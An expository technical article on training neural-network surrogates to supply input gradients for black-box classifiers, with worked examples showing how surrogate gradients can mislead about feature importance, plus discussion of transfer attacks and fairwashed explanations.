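# Differentiable surrogate models for explaining black-box classifiers whose gradients are unavailable

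## How a trained surrogate supplies a missing gradient

A differentiable surrogate is a model, nearly always a neural network, that an analyst trains to imitate a classifier whose input gradient she needs but cannot compute. The input gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes as each input feature changes. Many methods of explaining a single prediction start from it, and so do many methods of building inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

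Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees, here 100. An applicant earns £30,000, 80 of the trees vote to reject, and the lender turns her down. She asks which facts about her counted most. A natural way to answer is to compute how the rejection score responds to a small change in her income, her debts or her years in the job. For a forest, the result is zero for every feature, because a tree only compares features with thresholds (is income above £32,500?). One more pound of income doesn't take her past a threshold, so all 100 votes stay the same and the score stays at 0.8. A large enough raise does take her past one, but then several votes flip at once and the score jumps, and there is no derivative at a jump. The gradient therefore doesn't show the effect of income, even though income may well have decided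 her case.

A nearest-neighbour classifier has the same problem. It assigns a new input the majority class among the most similar training examples, so its output also changes only in jumps. Even the lender's engineers, who can read every threshold in the forest, can't get a useful gradient from it.

In other cases the gradient exists, but outsiders cannot access it. A company may host a neural network behind an interface that accepts an input, called a query, and returns only an output. Some interfaces return the full set of class probabilities, a soft label, such as (0.8, 0.2) for "reject" and "approve". Others return only the predicted class, a hard label, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both arrive as "reject". Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed the harder condition of hard labels when they attacked hosted classifiers, arguing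 that outsiders get labels more often than probabilities. Both obstacles can occur together, as when a bank hosts a forest and discloses only its decisions. "Black box" here means any classifier whose outputs one can observe but whose gradient one cannot compute.

### The procedure

The remedy is the same in all these situations, since it needs only pairs of inputs and outputs.

1. Collect inputs that resemble those the black box handles in use: past applications, public images, or artificial examples. The choice matters. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, and their imitators failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the classifier was built for.
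2. Query the black box on each input and record the answer. Whether past borrowers in fact repaid plays no part, because the target is the forest's behaviour.
3. Train a neural network on the recorded answers. This network is the surrogate; other authors call it a substitute, a student or a proxy.
4. Freeze the network's weights and differentiate its output with respect to its input. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients during training, does this too if one carries it back past the first layer to the input itself.
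5. Check the result on the black box. If the surrogate's gradient singles out income, change the income on the application and query the forest again.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) applied the core of this method to a small dataset, using a smooth statistical model instead of a network. Their data described 150 iris flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals. A nearest-neighbour classifier, trained to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species, misclassified 4 of 50 test flowers. To imitate it, they placed a bell-shaped bump on every training flower and defined the probability of a class at any point as that class's share of the total height there. They chose the bump width that minimised disagreement with the original classifier, and the best fit had an error of 3%. The imitator's gradients ran mainly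 along petal length and petal width, but in opposite directions for the two other species, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference. Four features are an easy case, and Baehrens and colleagues warn that fitting the imitator in high dimensions takes care, although they note that it helps to be able to label as much training data as needed with the original classifier.

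Training one model to imitate another predates its use for supplying gradients. In 2006 Buciluǎ and colleagues compressed large ensembles of models into small neural networks by training the networks on the ensembles' predictions. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues developed the idea under the name distillation, using a large network's class probabilities as training targets. Both groups wanted a model that took less computation to run. *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (2018) cites both as forerunners of its own method, which fits a specially structured network to the predictions of tree ensembles in order to explain them.

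Differentiating the surrogate gives the surrogate's own gradient, which depends partly on the surrogate's design. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in the smoothness of the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit. Sharper functions produced grainier gradients. These networks learned from ordinary datasets rather than from a black box's outputs, but there is no obvious reason the source of the labels should matter here. Two analysts who train different networks on the same forest's outputs should therefore expect somewhat different gradients.

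### The training loss

Training needs a number for how badly the surrogate's output misses the black box's, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the black box gives to "reject" for some applicant and $q$ the surrogate's probability for the same class. The loss for that applicant is

$$L = -\big[\,p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\,\big],$$

where log is the natural logarithm. A hard label makes $p$ either 1 or 0, so that only one term survives: $-\log q$ for a rejection, $-\log(1-q)$ for an approval. Training needs both terms. With the first alone, a surrogate that gave every applicant $q=1$ would have a loss of zero.

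For many classes the surrogate computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss sums over the classes:

$$q_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad L=-\sum_c p_c\log q_c .$$

Training minimises the average of $L$ over all queried inputs. For soft labels it is easy to see where the minimum lies. Adding and subtracting $\sum_c p_c\log p_c$ gives

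$$-\sum_c p_c\log q_c \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_c p_c\log p_c}_{\text{entropy of the black box's output}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}}_{\text{Kullback-Leibler divergence}} .$$

The entropy depends only on the black box, so training the surrogate doesn't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, is never negative and equals zero only when $q_c=p_c$ for every class. The loss is therefore smallest when the surrogate's output matches the black box's exactly.

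For the rejected applicant the forest's output is (0.8, 0.2). Suppose a half-trained surrogate gives (0.6, 0.4). Then

$$L=-0.8\log 0.6-0.2\log 0.4\approx 0.409+0.183=0.592 .$$

The forest's entropy accounts for 0.500 of this loss, and the divergence accounts for the other 0.092, which is the only part that training can remove. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $q_c-p_c$, which is −0.2 for "reject" and +0.2 for "approve", so the next training step raises the "reject" logit and lowers the "approve" logit.

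If the forest had returned only "reject", the loss would be $-\log 0.6\approx 0.511$, and it would fall to zero only as $q$ approached 1. Training on the hard label therefore pushes the surrogate towards certainty about this applicant, even though a fifth of the trees voted the other way. In practice the surrogate seldom becomes certain, because similar applicants with the opposite label counteract the push and because training stops. But the gradient measures how steeply the surrogate's output rises across the boundary between the classes, and with hard labels that steepness depends a good deal on the length of training and the size of the network.

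Soft labels do not fully solve the problem, because the loss compares outputs only at the queried inputs and does not measure the slope between them. A perfect surrogate for a forest would reproduce every flat stretch and jump, so its gradient would be as useless as the forest's. The network helps because it is a continuous function that smooths over the steps.

### Tools that run on the gradient

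The simplest explanation is the input gradient. In the version of Baehrens and colleagues, the sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability of the class, and the size shows how strongly. The gradient serves as a rough attribution, which is a score for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. However, it reflects only how the function behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output.

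Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say, or an average applicant) to the actual input $x$. For feature $i$ of a model $F$ the attribution is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the flat function's feature an attribution of 1, as it should. The attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In a footnote, they require $F$ to be continuous, which a forest is not. If the forest scored an average applicant at 0.3 and the rejected one at 0.8, the attributions should sum to 0.5. But the gradient is zero along the line between the two applicants except at isolated jumps, so every attribution is zero. The method works on the surrogate, but there the attributions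 add up to the difference between two of the surrogate's outputs. They account for the forest's 0.5 only to the extent that the two models agree at both ends of the line.

Shapley values, the best-known alternative, require no gradient. To compute them, one changes the features one by one from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the explanation method SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. An analyst can compute Shapley values from the forest's own outputs, but normally uses only a sample of the orders, since ten features already have 3,628,800. Shapley values also measure something slightly different from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller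 of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute all of the output to the first feature, which is the smaller one along the whole line from baseline to input, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. A disagreement between a surrogate's integrated gradients and a black box's Shapley values may therefore come from the methods and not from the models. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

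The rejected applicant might care less about attributions than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that receives a different class. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for one by minimising

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x'),$$

where $x'$ is now the candidate, $f(x')$ the model's output for it, $y'$ the output one wants, and $d$ the distance from the original input. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on reaching $y'$. The choice of $d$ turns out to matter a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what would have brought each prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, one student's counterfactual had a prior grade-point average of −1.6. They then summed the absolute changes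 instead, dividing each by the typical spread of its feature, and the same student's counterfactual changed nothing but the entrance-exam score, from 48 to 32.4. An optimiser that follows the gradient of $f$ does the searching, which is why Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, put a trained surrogate in the place of $f$ when they adapt the idea to black boxes.

An attacker asks for nearly the same thing as the applicant, except that the change should escape notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign step:

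$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is the training loss of a model with weights $\theta$ for the input $x$ and its correct class $y$. The step moves every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes have a large effect. If the model has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the step shifts its output by $\epsilon mn$, which grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon=0.25$, the step raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. They computed that step from the classifier's own gradient. An attacker without access to the gradient computes the step on a surrogate and sends the altered input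 to the black box.

### Surrogates made for reading

Much of the literature on explanation uses "surrogate" in a different sense. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) defines a surrogate as an interpretable model that approximates a complex one, so that people can read it in place of the complex model. A neural network with thousands of weights does not meet this definition.

LIME is the most familiar readable surrogate. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) take one input, make several thousand altered versions of it, query the black box on each, and fit a linear model to the outputs, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. They limit the linear model to a handful of features, and its coefficients are the explanation. The explanation holds only near that input, so each new input needs a new fit. LIME also works on forests, and they report that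 explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest takes under three seconds on a laptop. A missing gradient alone is therefore not a reason to train a neural surrogate. Training one makes sense when a tool requires gradients, as integrated gradients and the fast gradient sign step do, or when one fitted model is to be reused for many inputs.

A surrogate can also be a small decision tree, fitted so that people can read it. *ReasonX* (2026) gives an example in which a neural network labels a dataset and a tree at most three levels deep learns those labels. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes an earlier program, Trepan, that builds such a tree using only a network's answers to queries. In these cases the model under study has a gradient and its surrogate has none, the reverse of using a surrogate to supply a missing gradient. The tree's designers accept a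 looser fit so that someone can follow its eight or fewer final branches. A neural surrogate can be as large as the fit requires, since nobody reads it, but it puts a second opaque model between the analyst and the one she wanted to understand.

### Measuring a surrogate

How good the imitation is depends on what the analyst wants from it, and three different measures are in use.

Prediction fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's. For hard labels, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree, and the analyst should measure it on inputs held out of training. If the surrogate and the forest agree on 960 of 1,000 such applicants, the fidelity is 96%. The analyst should compare that figure with a simple baseline, because if the forest rejects 90% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everybody already reaches 90%. Prediction fidelity also does not measure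 accuracy on the task. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network's output but predicted the real outcomes worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Attribution fidelity is how closely the surrogate's attributions match those measured on the black box. Since the black box has no usable gradient, the analyst measures its attributions by setting one feature to a reference value, querying again, and recording how much the score changes. The analyst repeats this over many features and inputs, then correlates the measured effects with the surrogate's attributions. With hard labels, most of the effects are often zero because changing a single feature rarely changes the class, and the analyst then has to change several features at a time.

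An attacker cares mainly about the transfer rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs made with the surrogate that the black box also misclassifies.

A surrogate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If income and postcode are correlated among the lender's applicants and the forest uses income, a surrogate that relied on postcode could match the forest's predictions for nearly everyone and still give the rejected applicant the wrong reason. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that language models agreed more closely on answers than on which parts of the text drove them. The transfer rate can be high even when attributions are poor, because the fast gradient sign step uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. It can also be low when prediction fidelity is high, because an adversarial change may move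 an input into a region that the training queries didn't cover.

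## A constructed example: matching labels, different gradients

If a surrogate relies on postcode where the forest relies on income, the error is hard to detect because nobody knows for certain what the forest relies on. We can avoid this problem by using a black box with a simple rule that we choose ourselves. Suppose it takes two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It ignores $x_2$, so a correct explanation attributes the output entirely to $x_1$. The analyst doesn't know the rule. She trains a surrogate on the black box's hard labels and computes the surrogate's gradient, but the labels leave much of that gradient undetermined.

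### Steepness

The simplest surrogate that fits is the logistic curve $\sigma(kx_1)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the two-class form of softmax and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For any positive $k$ it lies above one half exactly when $x_1$ is positive, so its prediction fidelity is 100%. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_1}\sigma(kx_1)=k\,\sigma(kx_1)\big(1-\sigma(kx_1)\big).$$

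At $x_1=1$, the gradient is about 0.197 for $k=1$ and about 0.00045 for $k=10$. These differ by a factor of more than 400, even though the two surrogates assign the same label to every input. At the boundary, the surrogate with $k=10$ has the larger gradient, 2.5 compared with 0.25 for $k=1$.

With hard labels, no finite $k$ minimizes the training loss, so the gradient the analyst reports depends on when she stops training. The loss on a single input is $\log(1+e^{-k|x_1|})$, which falls as $k$ grows for every input off the boundary. If $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average loss is about 0.41 at $k=1$ and 0.065 at $k=10$, and it approaches zero only as $k$ goes to infinity. For large $k$, the average loss falls at a rate of about $0.66/k^2$ per unit of $k$, so under gradient descent $k$ grows roughly as the cube root of training time, and reaching twice the steepness takes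 about eight times as long.

She could add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to give $k$ a best value, but the penalty would determine that value. With a penalty of $\mu k^2/2$, the loss is lowest at $k\approx 8.6$ for $\mu=0.001$ and at $k\approx 18.7$ for $\mu=0.0001$. The gradient at $x_1=1$ is about 0.0016 in the first case and below 0.0000002 in the second, roughly a ten-thousandfold difference, and the black box provides no basis for choosing between the two settings.

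Some uses of the gradient still work. Every one of these surrogates puts its whole gradient on $x_1$, with the right sign, so each ranks the features of a single input correctly and gives the fast gradient sign step the right direction. Integrated gradients are also less affected. From a baseline of $x_1=-1$ to an input of $x_1=1$, they give $x_1$ an attribution of 0.46 when $k=1$ and 0.9999 when $k=10$, while the black box's output changes by 1.

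### Correlated features

A surrogate can also credit the wrong feature. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, as two measures of the same person's income might be, and that the surrogate outputs 1 when $x_1+x_2$ is positive. Each feature then gets half the gradient, although the black box doesn't use $x_2$.

To find how often the two models agree, start with the correlation between $x_1$ and the sum:

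$$r=\frac{1+0.99}{\sqrt{2+2\times 0.99}}=\sqrt{0.995}\approx 0.9975 .$$

Two normal variables with this correlation behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two axes separated by an angle of $\theta=\arccos r\approx 4.05°$. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Its projections have opposite signs only when that direction falls in one of two wedges, each $\theta$ wide, so the models disagree on $2\theta/360°\approx 2.25\%$ of inputs and agree on about 97.7%.

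Most people would accept a fidelity of 97.7%. The disagreements don't look suspicious either, because they all lie close to the boundary, where any surrogate makes mistakes. The signs of $x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ can differ only if $|x_1|$ is less than half the gap between the two features, and with this correlation, that almost never happens when $|x_1|$ is above 0.2. At an ordinary input such as (1, 1), both models output 1, but the surrogate attributes half of that output to $x_2$, which the black box does not use.

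Training does split the credit between the two features at first. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves them in the ratio 1 to 0.99, because the labels are almost equally correlated with both features. Later steps can distinguish the features, but only through a weak signal. We can write $x_2=0.99\,x_1+0.141\,z$, where $z$ is noise unrelated to the label, so any weight on $x_2$ adds some of $z$ to the surrogate's score. Because the loss is convex (it curves upwards), this noise raises the average loss, which is lowest when $x_2$ has no weight. The credit therefore shifts to $x_1$ with plenty of queries and long training, but remains split if training is short.

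Weight decay stops the drift partway because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, so two weights of 5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 10. With the same form of penalty as before, $x_2$ receives 46% of the best-fitting surrogate's gradient at $\mu=0.01$, 36% at $\mu=0.001$ and 17% at $\mu=0.0001$. Weight decay is the usual guard against an overconfident surrogate, but here it also spreads credit that belongs to a single feature across two.

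With only 20 queries, there is a 63% chance that the equal-weights surrogate matches every label, leaving no evidence against it in the data. With 1,000 queries, about 23 disagreements are expected. The analyst can also choose queries that separate the features. If she draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, the angle between the two rules becomes 45° and their agreement falls to 75%, so fitting the labels soon requires dropping $x_2$. But many of these queries describe people who don't exist, and a surrogate trained too far from real inputs may imitate the black box badly on the real ones.

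### Ripples

Hard labels are an easy target for this sort of objection, so suppose instead that the black box is smooth and returns exact probabilities. Call its output $f(x)$, for a single feature $x$, and let the surrogate return

$$f(x)+0.01\,\sin(x/0.001).$$

The added term changes the output by at most 0.01, but its derivative is $10\cos(x/0.001)$, so the gradient is off by as much as 10. For comparison, the gradient of the logistic curve with $k=1$ is never above 0.25.

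A small error can only have a steep slope if it also bends sharply, and an inequality due to Edmund Landau makes this exact. Let $g$ be the difference between the surrogate's output and the black box's. If $|g|$ stays below $e$ and its second derivative stays below $M$ along the whole line, then

$$|g'(x)|\le\sqrt{2eM}.$$

To prove this, we expand $g(x+h)$ and $g(x-h)$ around $x$ and subtract. The $g(x)$ terms cancel, which gives $|g'(x)|\le e/h+hM/2$ for every positive $h$. The right-hand side is smallest at $h=\sqrt{2e/M}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2eM}$.

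With $e=0.01$ and $M=1$, the gradient error is at most $\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.14$. The ripple's gradient error can exceed this because its second derivative reaches 10,000, which raises the bound to 14. Near the end of the range, where there is room on only one side, the bound weakens to $2\sqrt{eM}$, or 0.2 in the example. With several features, the argument applies along each direction separately.

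The gradient bound scales with the square root of the output error, so reducing the bound tenfold by improving the fit requires a hundredfold cut in the output error. The inequality is also hard to apply in practice. It requires a bound on the output error at every point, but the analyst measures that error only on a sample of inputs. It also requires $M$, which depends partly on how sharply the black box bends, and she can compute this curvature for the surrogate but not for the black box. For a forest or the rule "$x_1>0$", no finite $M$ exists, so the inequality provides no bound.

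A pure sine wave is contrived, and a network has no particular reason to learn one. But milder versions occur in practice, such as the grainy gradients that Mehrpanah and colleagues got from sharper activation functions.

### Larger networks and more queries

If the black box is smooth, a good surrogate gradient does exist. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer whose activation function is bounded, not constant and continuously differentiable. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuously differentiable function and all its first derivatives at once, to any accuracy, everywhere on a closed and bounded region. The result extends to higher derivatives if the activation function has them. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White had proved a similar theorem in 1990 under stricter conditions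 on the activation function. *Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation* gives a later version by Pinkus, which allows unbounded activation functions as long as they are not polynomials. Neither version covers the popular ReLU activation, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, because it has a corner at zero and so is not differentiable there.

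These results show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find one. *On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* (1992) shows that networks trained by least squares learn both the function and its derivatives, provided that the number of hidden units and the size of the training set grow together. This result holds only in the limit, and an analyst with a fixed number of queries also needs to know how fast the error shrinks.

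Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out the best achievable speed. Suppose one observes a function of $d$ features with noise, at $n$ points, and the function has $p$ derivatives. The error in estimating a derivative of order $m$ then shrinks no faster than

$$n^{-(p-m)/(2p+d)},$$

where $m=0$ stands for the function itself and $m=1$ for its gradient. Take four features, as in the iris data, and $p=2$. The error in the values shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ and the error in the gradient as $n^{-1/8}$. Leaving out the constants, which differ from problem to problem, 10,000 queries bring the value error to 0.1 but the gradient error only to 0.32. Getting the gradient to 0.1 takes 100 million queries, the square of the first number. This fits with Landau's inequality, in which the gradient error also goes as the square root of the value error.

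Stone's setting includes noise, but many black boxes give exactly the same answer every time. Without noise, both errors shrink faster, as $n^{-p/d}$ for the values and $n^{-(p-1)/d}$ for the gradient. With $p=2$, the second exponent is half the first, so the gradient still needs the square of the number of queries that the values need for the same error.

Even so, differentiating a fitted model is not a wasteful way to estimate a gradient. According to *On a Projection Estimator of the Regression Function Derivative* (2021), Stone also proved that if an estimate of a function converges at the best possible rate, its derivative converges at the best possible rate for estimating the function's derivative. Another method could converge faster only by using something more than the function's smoothness, such as knowledge that most features don't matter.

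### Logits

Even a surrogate whose probabilities are right everywhere can mislead if the analyst differentiates its logits instead of its probabilities. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, note that explanation methods by convention work on the logits. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore changes every logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss's gradient unchanged.

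The constructed example shows how far this can go. Let the surrogate have the logits $z_1=x_1$ for class 1 and $z_0=0$ for class 0, so that its probability for class 1 is $\sigma(x_1)$. The gradient of $z_1$ is (1, 0), as it should be. Now add $5x_2$ to both logits:

$$\frac{e^{x_1+5x_2}}{e^{x_1+5x_2}+e^{5x_2}}=\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+1}=\sigma(x_1).$$

The probability hasn't changed, but the gradient of $z_1$ is now (1, 5), so the irrelevant feature looks five times as important as the relevant one.

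Training doesn't remove such a shared term. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $q_c-p_c$, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the average of the last layer's weights across classes therefore stays at its random initial value. The shared term still changes as the earlier layers train, but the loss doesn't push it toward any particular value.

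Logit gradients nonetheless often look sensible, which is a little surprising. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits implicitly model the distribution of each class's inputs, and that gradients look meaningful when this model is close to the true distribution. When they trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that brought the two closer together, the gradients became clearer and more explanatory, while pushing them apart had the opposite effect. If they are right, a surrogate's logit gradient may partly reflect which images the analyst chose to send, rather than how the black box classifies them.

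This problem, unlike the others, is easy to fix. The analyst can differentiate the probability or the difference between two logits, neither of which depends on the shared term. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly advise that tests that delete pixels should measure the change in probability or accuracy, since a change in a single logit may come from the shared term.

### Gradients made to order

The gradient errors so far have been accidental, but they can also be constructed deliberately. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that a classifier's labels put almost no constraint on its gradients. For any two-class classifier and any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the unrelated function's gradient everywhere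 except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

Their construction is easy to carry out on the rule "$x_1>0$". Choose $\sin x_2$ as the unrelated function, lift it by 2 on one side of the boundary and lower it by 2 on the other:

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}\sin x_2+2 & \text{if } x_1>0,\\ \sin x_2-2 & \text{if } x_1<0,\end{cases}$$

with a steep ramp joining the two halves inside the strip. Since $\sin x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $h$ is positive on the right and negative on the left, so its sign reproduces every label outside the strip, and the ramp can change sign exactly at the boundary. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient. Outside the strip the gradient of $h$ is therefore $(0,\cos x_2)$, and at the input (1, 0) it is (0, 1). The surrogate matches the black box perfectly and gives all the credit to the feature that the black box ignores.

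Integrated gradients would partly avoid the error in this example. On the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the score rises from −2 to 2, and the method attributes the whole rise to $x_1$ because the line crosses the ramp. But if the baseline is (0.5, 0) and the input is (1, 1), both on the same side, it attributes the whole change of $\sin 1\approx 0.84$ to $x_2$. Labels constrain how a surrogate's score changes across a boundary far more than how it changes between boundaries.

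The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but ordinary training is not designed to find the worst of them. Still, Black and colleagues found that networks trained on the same credit data often differed in which features mattered most.

Comparing full probabilities would rule out this construction, since $h$ would give the wrong ones. It would not rule out the construction by Anders and colleagues, which changes the classifier only away from realistic inputs. Real data rarely fill the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and the images people take lie on a curved surface, or manifold, of $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions. Training and testing fix the outputs on the manifold, and therefore the gradient along it, but not the gradient in the $D-d$ directions that leave it. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target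 explanation, there is another classifier with identical outputs on the whole manifold whose gradient, suitably scaled, differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. For 1,000-pixel images on a 20-dimensional manifold, the error would be at most 0.02.

They illustrate this with a bank that discriminates against women. Its classifier is logistic, with a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that expression to the score without changing any applicant's decision or probability. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Anyone who reads the gradient will conclude that the bank's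 decisions depend on income and taxes and hardly at all on gender. This is the earlier example of correlated features with the correlation raised from 0.99 to 1, so no number of realistic queries can separate the features.

For images, the manipulated network had to be trained. The first term of its loss penalises differences between its outputs and the original network's, as in any surrogate. The second term penalises differences between its explanation and a target, here a picture of the number 42. On three standard image datasets, the explanations closely resembled the 42, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network was enough to produce misleading explanations with all three methods tested: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

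A company that wants its black box to look harmless can give an auditor a surrogate with excellent prediction fidelity and whatever gradient the company chooses. This is called fairwashing, a term from work on surrogates that people can read. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents LaundryML, an algorithm that searches short lists of if-then rules for ones that closely imitate an unfair black box but score better on fairness. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) defines the attack relative to a "suing group", the people on whose cases the surrogate has to look both faithful and fair. Because a fairwashed rule list gives fairer answers than the black box, it has to disagree with the black box on some cases, and an auditor can look for a pattern in those disagreements. The manipulated networks of Anders and colleagues give nearly the same outputs as the originals, so an auditor has much less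 to find.

Anders and colleagues also propose a defence, which is to discard the part of the gradient that points off the sheet. In the bank's case, this means removing the component along (0, 0.4, −1). The honest and manipulated classifiers then both have the gradient (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), in which gender again has the largest value. The hard part is finding the sheet. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. For a dataset of colour photographs, the neighbours were too far apart, so they trained a second network to describe the sheet, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The defence is just as useful for an honest surrogate, because its training data don't determine its gradient off the sheet either. The drawback is that the projected gradient can't show which of several correlated features the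 classifier uses. Here, income and taxes share credit in a fixed proportion, whichever of them the classifier uses.

### The gradient of a step

The black box's gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it doesn't exist, so it is unclear what a surrogate's gradient could be right about. Hornik uses nearly the same rule to show that his theorem can't always be extended to functions that are smooth only on each side of a gap. A function that is 0 on the left and 1 on the right has derivatives on both sides, but no continuous function can approximate it with a worst-case error below one half near the jump. Averaging the error over inputs solves this problem for the outputs but not for the gradient. The total area between $\sigma(kx_1)$ and the step is about $1.39/k$, which approaches zero as the curve gets steeper. The area under the curve's gradient is always 1, because the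 curve climbs from 0 to 1, and the step's gradient is zero on both sides of the boundary, so the total gradient error is also 1. A better fit concentrates the gradient in a narrower band without reducing this total.

It is more useful to read the surrogate as describing a smoothed version of the black box. For the logistic curve, this description is exact. Suppose we make many copies of an input, add random noise to $x_1$ in each, and record the share that the black box labels 1. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of $1.81/k$, that share is $\sigma(kx_1)$. Both gradients at $x_1=1$ are then correct, but for different amounts of noise. The share of 1s rises with $x_1$ at a rate of 0.197 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.81, and at a rate of 0.00045 when the standard deviation is 0.18, because noise that small seldom moves an input from 1 across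 the boundary at 0.

This reading separates harmless disagreements from harmful ones. Two surrogates that differ in steepness smooth the same rule by different amounts, and both can be right. The surrogate that gives half its gradient to $x_2$ is wrong at any amount of smoothing, because adding noise that doesn't depend on the input never makes the black box respond to $x_2$. However, the amount of smoothing in a trained network isn't specified anywhere. It depends on the training time, the penalty and the activation function, and it may vary from one region of inputs to another. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe a related problem in networks that do have gradients. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image produces cleaner pictures, but it explains a smoothed version of the network. They measure how far the smoothed version's gradients depart from the original's and call this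 the "explanation gap".

The analyst has to run this check on a black box by querying it. At the input (1, 1), the equal-weights surrogate implies that lowering $x_2$ to −3 would change the answer. She sends (1, −3) and the black box still answers 1, so the surrogate is wrong about $x_2$. She then sends (−1, 1) and the answer changes to 0, which confirms that $x_1$ matters. The changes have to be large enough, because moving $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the answer and would wrongly suggest that $x_1$ doesn't matter either.

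They also take her away from realistic inputs. When the correlation is 0.99, the gap between the two features has a standard deviation of 0.14. At (−1, 1) the gap is 2, about fourteen standard deviations, so no such input will turn up in the data. If she makes a realistic change instead, lowering both features together to (−1, −1), the answer changes but she can't tell which feature caused it.

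## A random forest explained through a neural surrogate

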